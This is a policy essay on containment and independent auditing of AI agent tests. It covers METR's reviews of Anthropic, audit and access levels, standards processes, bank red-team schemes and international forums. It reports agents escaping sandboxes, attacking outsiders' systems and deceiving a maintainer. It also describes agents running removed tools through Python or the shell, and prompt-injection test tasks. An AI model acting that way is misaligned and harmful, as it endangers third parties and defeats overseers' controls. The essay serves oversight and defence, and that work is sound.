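The heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum then published an open letter in September 2026 setting five minimum conditions.

Evaluators should be independent. No AI company should own or govern them, their payment should never depend on their findings, and they should have full editorial control. Each company should also bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with its staff.

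The third condition is transparency about methods, findings, access and terms. Companies could still redact a report, but only within a time limit and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board. That might have mattered at OpenAI in June, when the staff on call let a test continue after an alert, because an evaluator who saw the alert and disagreed could have told the board.

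The fourth condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The fifth is that they have the same access to data, tools and rooms as a highly privileged employee, and can talk candidly and privately with staff.

None of the five conditions covers the evaluator's own test environment. Embedding reduces this problem, because an evaluator inside the company can run agents in the company's sandboxes rather than its own, but doesn't remove it, since OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes.

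The letter cites AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, as an example of how such conditions could become formal requirements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, was among the first to use it. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions", such as enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation. A rule on containment would fit well in such a standard, and evaluators could adopt it without waiting for legislation.

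### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reviewer can learn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or habits that conflict with what their developer wants. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

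Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low because the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely given how they are trained and tested, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from most kinds of misalignment. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to the training and safeguards, which are the parts Anthropic controls.

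Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider could have known from the published report.

A reviewer is much less likely to find something a company has missed by reading the company's report than by reading its raw records. In the spring, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that test machines were online, so a report written then would have described them as isolated, and a reviewer would have had no reason to doubt it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), collecting raw records for METR led Anthropic to its fourth incident before METR had read any of them.

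METR has since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks.

In November METR published two assessments based on extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set this norm itself, and METR was checking whether the company had applied it correctly.

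The other assessment is harder for outsiders to use. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using measurements from model training, figures on computing power used, internal forecasts and staff interviews. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

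This problem should affect containment checks less. An assessor can report that it tried and failed to reach the internet from every machine in a test environment without revealing anything about how to train a model.

Some of METR's own staff think it is too early to talk about auditing. Writing in her own name, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies' models do well on alignment benchmarks, she says, but training may simply have taught them to do well on those benchmarks. She adds that the companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

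She is persuasive about loss of control. Containment is much easier to assess, because a developer can make a claim precise enough to test, such as "no machine in this environment can contact an outside address", and an assessor can try to disprove it in an afternoon. Delaying the easy checks until the hard ones are ready would be a mistake.

### Levels of audit and levels of access

Two research proposals from January 2026 try to make outside checking routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* ranks audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

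The first level matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all advanced AI. The second uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The levels apply fairly naturally to a sandbox. In a basic audit, the auditor might read the developer's description of its network. In a deeper one, the auditor would inspect the configuration, try to break out of the sandbox, and ask night staff how they would respond to an alert. Because these audits cover the organisation and not just its products, they could include internal tests of models that nobody plans to release, such as the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

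Under the proposal, findings would also lapse once their assumptions stopped being true. That suits containment well. OpenAI changed its controls before restarting its tests in July, so any assurance an auditor had given in June would have needed renewing.

The proposal covers accidents that auditors might cause in less detail. It suggests legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established best practice. If best practice included containment, an evaluator who left a connection open could lose that protection. The proposal also includes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies.

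Charnock and colleagues divide what outside evaluators need from a developer into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
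| AL2, "grey-box" | See some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's Code of Practice asks for but leaves undefined. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets evaluators debug their tests, which is how they can find a task that cannot be solved or a machine that should not be online.

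For outside evaluators, a lower access level may mean a more dangerous test. Even an evaluator with black-box access may receive a version of the model that refuses nothing and has its filters switched off, and connecting that model to a command line takes no further access. The accidents at AISI and Irregular could all have happened at AL1. A researcher with AL3 access, by contrast, might spend weeks studying the model's internals and never run it as an agent. A containment norm therefore needs its own scale, based on what the agent could reach.

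*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) comes closer to regulating the evaluator. The framework, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, with support from Google. It lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a model: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, then assigns precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both.

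Several of its principles, such as least privilege, time limits on access and the assumption that somebody will eventually get in, would have limited the damage in 2026. But the seven categories mostly describe what people might do to a model or with one, so agents that attack strangers on their own initiative would need an eighth. Hurel and colleagues call their matrix a living document, and the same method would work for these agents. It would list the types of access an agent has, rate the danger to outsiders, and state whether the developer or the evaluator must deal with it.

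### How a technical standard is made

International standards come mainly from two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards organisations. A project starts with a proposal, which needs support from two-thirds of the committee members who vote and a promise of experts from four or five countries, depending on the committee's size. A working group then drafts the text and the committee comments on it.

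The draft then goes to all member countries for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text still needs technical changes, an eight-week final vote follows. ISO plans its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months, so a standard proposed right after the July incidents would appear between early 2028 and the summer of 2029.

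ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A developer can obtain a certificate of compliance, and a companion standard of 2025 sets requirements for the firms that issue the certificates. The certificate shows that a company has a process for dealing with risks, but not that any particular sandbox is closed.

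SC 42 is also producing a series on testing AI, including work on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). ISO/IEC 17025, an older standard for all laboratories, requires that laboratory conditions do not invalidate the results. Evaluators could borrow its accreditation system, but they would have to add a rule to protect people and systems outside the laboratory.

NIST has tried to shorten the process with "zero drafts". It collects comments from anyone interested, writes a fairly complete text, and gives it to a standards body to work from. In July 2025 it published an outline for a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. The outline is deliberately general because it has to suit medical scanners as well as chatbots. Rules for hacking agents would need a narrower document, and the ten practices that NIST published with the NSA and CISA in October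 2026 would make a good starting text.

Standards often leave assessors much to interpret. The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, plans to spell out the criteria in open specifications. OpenAI says the specifications will be modular and cover models, infrastructure and applications, so that whoever builds on one part can reuse the evidence about it.

Suppose a standard required evaluators to "restrict network access to what the task needs". An Appia-style criterion could require the assessor to attempt a connection from each machine, then try to make every internal service fetch an outside page, and record the results. The second test would have had a fair chance of exposing the weakness in OpenAI's software service. Reusing assessments would also help. Irregular tests models for at least four developers, and all of them could rely on one recent assessment of its environments.

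The drawback is uneven participation. OpenAI also sits on SC 42, belongs to NIST's AI consortium and contributes to half a dozen other standards groups. Few non-profits can afford to send people to that many meetings, and nobody represents the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Public comment on zero drafts partly addresses this.

### How banks arrange to be attacked

Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, under which hired security testers attack a bank's live systems the way criminals or hostile states would. The European Central Bank introduced a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires such tests at the most important financial institutions, normally at least every three years. Most of the bank's defenders don't know that the attack is a test, so the conditions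 are about as realistic as possible.

The bank, which owns the systems under attack, gives permission for the test. The financial authorities decide which institutions to test, and under the EU rules they also approve the scope. A small control team inside the bank knows about the exercise, follows it throughout, and can halt it if something looks likely to break. Afterwards, the authority in an EU country certifies that the test followed the rules.

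The testers also need credentials. CBEST uses companies and individuals accredited by CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry. EU law requires testers to have proven expertise, and to be certified or adhere to a formal code of conduct. It also requires an independent report on how they manage the risks of their own work, and insurance against their misconduct and negligence. The proposals for AI evaluators mostly lack those last two requirements.

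| | Live test of a bank in the EU | AISI's cyber tests of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits the attack? | The bank, within a scope the authority has approved | AISI, for its own ranges; the outsiders its agents attacked had permitted nothing |
| Who vouches for the tester? | A certifying body or formal code, plus an independent report on risk | No outside body had to |
| Who can stop it? | A control team at the target, which follows the test throughout | AISI's staff, once a security system had raised the alarm |
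| Who checks it afterwards? | The financial authority, every time | METR, because AISI asked after an accident |

The bank schemes also deal sensibly with testers who get stuck. The control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a password or a foothold inside the network, so that they can move to the next stage without losing weeks. An evaluator could do the same for an agent. After a set number of failed attempts, the harness would supply the missing credential, and the transcript would record that the agent needed help. The agent would then have less reason to look for a workaround, and the evaluator would still learn how it performs in the later stages.

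The comparison with human testers has limits. A human tester knows whose computers are in scope and can go to prison for attacking others, but that threat doesn't deter an agent. Certifying an evaluator's staff shows that they can set up and stop a test, but not whether next month's model will stay within scope. Accreditation for AI testing should therefore depend on the test environment and procedures as much as on the staff.

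A bank can also consent only for itself. The precedent supports live tests against organisations that have volunteered and have their own control team monitoring the test, but not giving a hacking agent access to the open internet.

### Money, staff and speed

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not nearly enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic could revoke any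 authority METR has there.

The bank schemes suggest that payment is the smaller problem. Banks choose and pay the testers who attack their systems, and this works tolerably well because a public authority sees the results and can require fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes further protections, including standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit.

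Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers. METR can publish damning findings if Anthropic doesn't redact them, but it cannot order anyone to stop a test unless a law or contract gives it that power.

The shortage of qualified people is just as much of a problem. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and under the White House Accord six companies are supposed to have outside auditors by the end of December. Very few people can judge whether a model is hiding its intentions, but checking a sandbox takes mostly ordinary security skills, and the firms that banks hire to attack their systems have plenty of staff with those skills. Anthropic has already engaged the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR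 and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has more experience than most with the consequences of a failed sandbox.

Expanding auditing could lower its quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that audits may turn into box-ticking, and an auditor working from a checklist might well have approved OpenAI's software service, which looked like a local library. Assessors should be people who would try to break what they are assessing.

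Standards bodies can also be slow. European ones missed an April 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They can move faster when someone else has already written a draft. Britain published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and by April the European standards body ETSI had issued a technical specification based on it.

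Separating the requirements for a test environment from the methods for checking them also helps. A requirement that no agent can reach a system without its owner's agreement would have applied to OpenAI's software service in July, and should still make sense in 2030. The list of escape routes to test will need revising every few months as models find new ones. A committee whose votes each take 12 weeks is badly suited to maintaining that list, and evaluators who watch agents every day could do it much better.

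## Can countries agree on common norms?

An agent with an internet connection can attack a computer in any country, so the people a test endangers may live under a different government from the people running it. AISI works in Britain, but the open-source maintainer its agents tried to deceive could have lived anywhere. OpenAI is American, and its agents took over a German-language wiki. If a victim lives abroad, their government may have had no say in how the evaluator set up the test.

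Testing is also easy to move to another country. A high-security biology laboratory takes years to build, but an evaluator can rent computers abroad in an afternoon and run the agent's commands there. If one country required a sealed sandbox and its neighbour did not, a developer could run its tests in the neighbouring country. There is no public case of a developer doing this, perhaps because few countries have rules strict enough to be worth avoiding. EU law limits what a developer would gain by moving its tests, because it applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based.

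Governments broadly accept that they need to cooperate. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told a meeting hosted by France in November that cooperation was essential because the effects of advanced AI cross borders, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Governments have made much less progress on agreeing what a safe test should look like.

### The International Network

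The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has done the most work of any group on shared test methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Britain also became the Network's coordinator.

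Members still have national aims. The American institute, which hosted the San Diego meeting, said in February that it would use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST, 2026).

The Network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have software or another model grade the answers. It recommends that they try out prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why.

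The document does not cover agent tests. The Network says that many of the document's practices apply to such tests, but that agents raise further questions, including "sandbox configuration". For those questions, the document refers readers to other publications, such as a draft from NIST and a protocol from METR.

The document therefore mentions containment only in passing. The Network recommends careful sandboxing and turning off internet access where it is not essential, but it does so to stop models from cheating. Disconnecting a machine would also protect outsiders. But the document contains no guidance on live monitoring, stopping a run or notifying victims for evaluators who decide that internet access is essential, as AISI in effect did in July.

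The timing partly explains the gap. The bibliography shows that the drafters consulted many of their sources in March, months before the incidents became public. In February, AISI said evaluators had not yet settled on best practice for testing whole AI systems, as opposed to models. AISI reported that when the Network met in Seoul in July, members agreed to work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents. That work is the obvious place to add containment.

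### A joint test of agents

The Network's members had already tried a shared procedure for testing agents in their third joint exercise, in July 2025, which had two strands. The United States did not take part, although the exercise used the US institute's version of one benchmark.

| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Ran the tests | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
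| Other work | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea translated tasks and marked results | Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results |
| Models | A large closed model and a smaller open-weight one as agents; two others as judges | Two open-weight models |
| Tasks | 156 per language | 40 from Cybench and 79 from InterCode |
| Languages | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu | Not varied |

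Some tasks in the fraud and leaks strand were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The remaining requests were harmless but vague or risky, such as posting some tweets, one of which contained a password. Averaged across the languages, the larger model passed 46% of the time and the smaller one 23%.

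The larger model did better in English overall, but the smaller one passed about 24% of tasks in English and 35% in French. In one task, the agents were told to pose as customer service staff for a Kenyan telephone company and send a customer a fraudulent link. Both refused in English but complied in Telugu. The Canadian testers found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks unfinished because they could not use the tools, and predicted that the models would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A norm that required tests only in English would miss both problems.

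In the hacking strand, the institutes started from the same settings, with ten attempts per task, and then each varied something different. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered only one model's performance. The published report identifies that model as Model E in the statistical analysis but as Model F in the list of key findings. Model E is probably correct, because the analysis shows its average score falling by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

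In the tool experiment, the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python code but left Python installed on the machine, so the agents ran it from the command line. When the testers removed the command-line tools instead, the agents ran commands through Python. Evaluators therefore can't contain an agent just by removing a tool from its list if the agent can get the same ability another way.

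Internet access affected the scores too. An automated scan of the InterCode runs found failed connection attempts in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. On one task, both models failed all ten times, and the testers traced a failure to a file the agent could not download. Two institutes with different rules on internet access could report different scores for the same model, so they need a common rule for accurate comparison as well as safety.

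### How comparable were the results?

The exercise was not designed to compare testers. Singapore ran the main tests in its strand, and the report breaks down the hacking results by model rather than by institute. The English results in the fraud and leaks strand allow the closest comparison, because several countries discussed them in their own appendices. AISI and its partners ran each model only once in each language, so the countries' figures should all describe the same answers. Yet Canada gives the larger model's pass rate as 57.1%, South Korea as 59.5% and France as 60%.

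That gap is only four or five tasks out of 156, but it is wider in percentage terms for some smaller groups of tasks. On 25 harmless but risky tasks in English, Japan found that the smaller model passed seven (28%), while Australia found that it passed three (12%). Japan warns that its labels for the models may differ from the main report's, but most of its other figures match Australia's closely. Testers disagreed over borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some also left unclear cases unscored, while others marked them as a pass or a fail.

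The agents were also inconsistent. One of the hacking models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks, and the other model did so for 39. Two institutes that each ran a task once could easily get opposite results even if they followed the same procedure. More attempts reduced the uncertainty, which levelled off after about five.

The testers therefore recommended agreeing in advance on how to mark ambiguous tasks, reporting results separately for each type of task, and reading what an agent did as well as checking its final answer. AISI noted that earlier exercises had already shown how small changes in method can greatly change the results.

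Testers may well disagree about whether an agent's action was out of scope, so countries that want to compare or count incidents would first have to agree on examples. There is much less room for disagreement when checking whether a sandbox has an open connection.

### The other forums

Several other groups of countries are working on AI safety, but none has published detailed rules for containing a test.

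| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers on testing | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Nine countries and the EU | Best practice for automated tests of models; agents to follow | China, Brazil and Israel, which have their own institutes |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Voluntary reports by developers | China, South Korea, Singapore |
| Paris Call | Six or nine countries, and nine or ten companies | Outside tests "where appropriate"; warnings about incidents | United States, China, Google, Meta |
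| US–China dialogue | Two governments | A channel for incidents | Every other government |
| United Nations | Nearly every country | A call for a framework within a year | Developers and evaluators have no vote |

The G7's main contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Developers voluntarily publish reports on how they follow its code of conduct. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai, 2026) reports that 31 organisations had done so under the latest version by October 2026, up from 19 in the first round. These reports can show what a developer says about its testing, but they are not inspections.

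G7 digital ministers met on 20 October under this year's French presidency and discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The chair's statement also called for a coordinated approach to sharing incident information. It favoured using existing bodies, including the International Network, and mentioned a new high-level group only as an option. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported no binding outcome.

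The Paris Call of 9 November goes further on paper. Developers that signed it promise to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. That wording lets a developer decide that a test is inappropriate or that its existing practices are enough. Their promise to build ways to shut models down is firmer and explicitly covers training and internal use, where OpenAI's trouble began.

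The most useful part for testing is about incidents. The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents the same way and of sharing information about serious cyber and control incidents and early signs of serious harm. They also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, though an agent breaking into one foreign company might not count as large-scale damage.

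The Paris declaration on AI sets no common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said that it lacked teeth. Sources also disagree on who signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the company Sakana AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed. The United States did not, although its Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

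The United States and China have their own talks. After a summit in September, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither step appears to include rules for running tests. The channel could still help if an American agent broke into a Chinese company's systems during a test, because the Chinese government might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack.

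The UN has the widest membership, but its proposals are the least detailed. On 23 November 2026, its secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A framework that nearly 200 governments could accept by late 2027 would probably state principles and leave the technical rules to others.

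### Where China stands

China is not a member of the International Network or the G7, and it did not sign the Paris Call. According to CEPA, however, it has its own testing institute, which would be a natural counterpart for the Network.

A norm would still cover some tests of Chinese models even if China did not adopt it. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators elsewhere can test them, as Frontier Security did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Those evaluators could follow the Network's rules whether or not Moonshot did. The norm would not cover the tests Moonshot runs before publishing a model, and an accident in one of those could harm people anywhere.

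Containment should be one of the easier subjects to work on with China, because neither side would have to reveal how it trains its models or what its hacking agents can do. Sharing the details of a successful escape is harder, because they could help the other side attack. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, can imagine sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. The G20 may offer another opportunity, since it includes China and the United States. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

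### Are there too many forums?

CEPA's article calls the current activity "a cacophony rather than solutions" and warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. Its author holds a policy fellowship funded by Google, which would benefit from fewer tests, but the concern is reasonable. Each forum takes up the time of the same few experts, and a government can sign one declaration and skip another. For example, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI on 21 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France did not sign. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration.

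So far, though, the forums have not contradicted one another on testing. The G7 statement and the Paris Call both point to the International Network, whose document refers readers to NIST and METR for guidance on sandboxes. Evaluators have hardly any international rules on containment to follow, which is a bigger problem than conflict between rules. Even if the forums merged, someone would still have to write those rules.

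An alternative to a single global body is mutual recognition, under which each country accepts tests done properly in another. The Paris Call leaves room for this, since it refers to safety standards "established or recognized" by national authorities. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have done something similar for chemicals since 1981. They accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and principles of good practice, but each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

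Mutual recognition can make testing AI agents safer by avoiding repeated tests, each of which is another chance for an accident. Suppose a round of hacking tests on a new model has a 5% chance of harming an outsider. If all ten members of the Network ran their own round, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one member ran the tests and the rest accepted the results, the chance would be 5%.

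A single tester can make mistakes that nobody catches. Other countries could check the tester's work, as in the 2025 exercise, when Singapore ran the agents and others read the transcripts and marked the results. A second reading can find scoring errors or out-of-scope actions that the first team missed, without putting anyone at risk. Rerunning the agent would be necessary only if the transcripts left serious doubt. But countries would have to trust each other with sensitive material, and the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should withhold some details of cyber tests from the public.

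Mutual recognition depends on common rules. The OECD system works only because its members first agreed on test methods and on how to inspect laboratories. An agreement on AI could likewise cover only tests that met a shared containment standard. A developer that moved its testing to a country with lax rules would then get results that other governments would not accept. At present, that would be a weak deterrent in Britain and the United States, where testing before release is voluntary. It would also not deter experiments whose results a developer never meant to submit, which may include OpenAI's test of its research model in July.

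Recognition also doesn't help a victim abroad who doesn't know what happened. Countries need a notification rule for such cases. An encouraging precedent dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when the Soviet Union and the United States both signed a convention requiring countries to give prompt warning of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. They did so without first agreeing on how to design a reactor. An AI version could require a government that learns of an agent's intrusion abroad to tell the other country within days. It would depend more on honesty than the nuclear convention does, because monitoring stations in other countries can detect a radioactive cloud, but some of the companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing.
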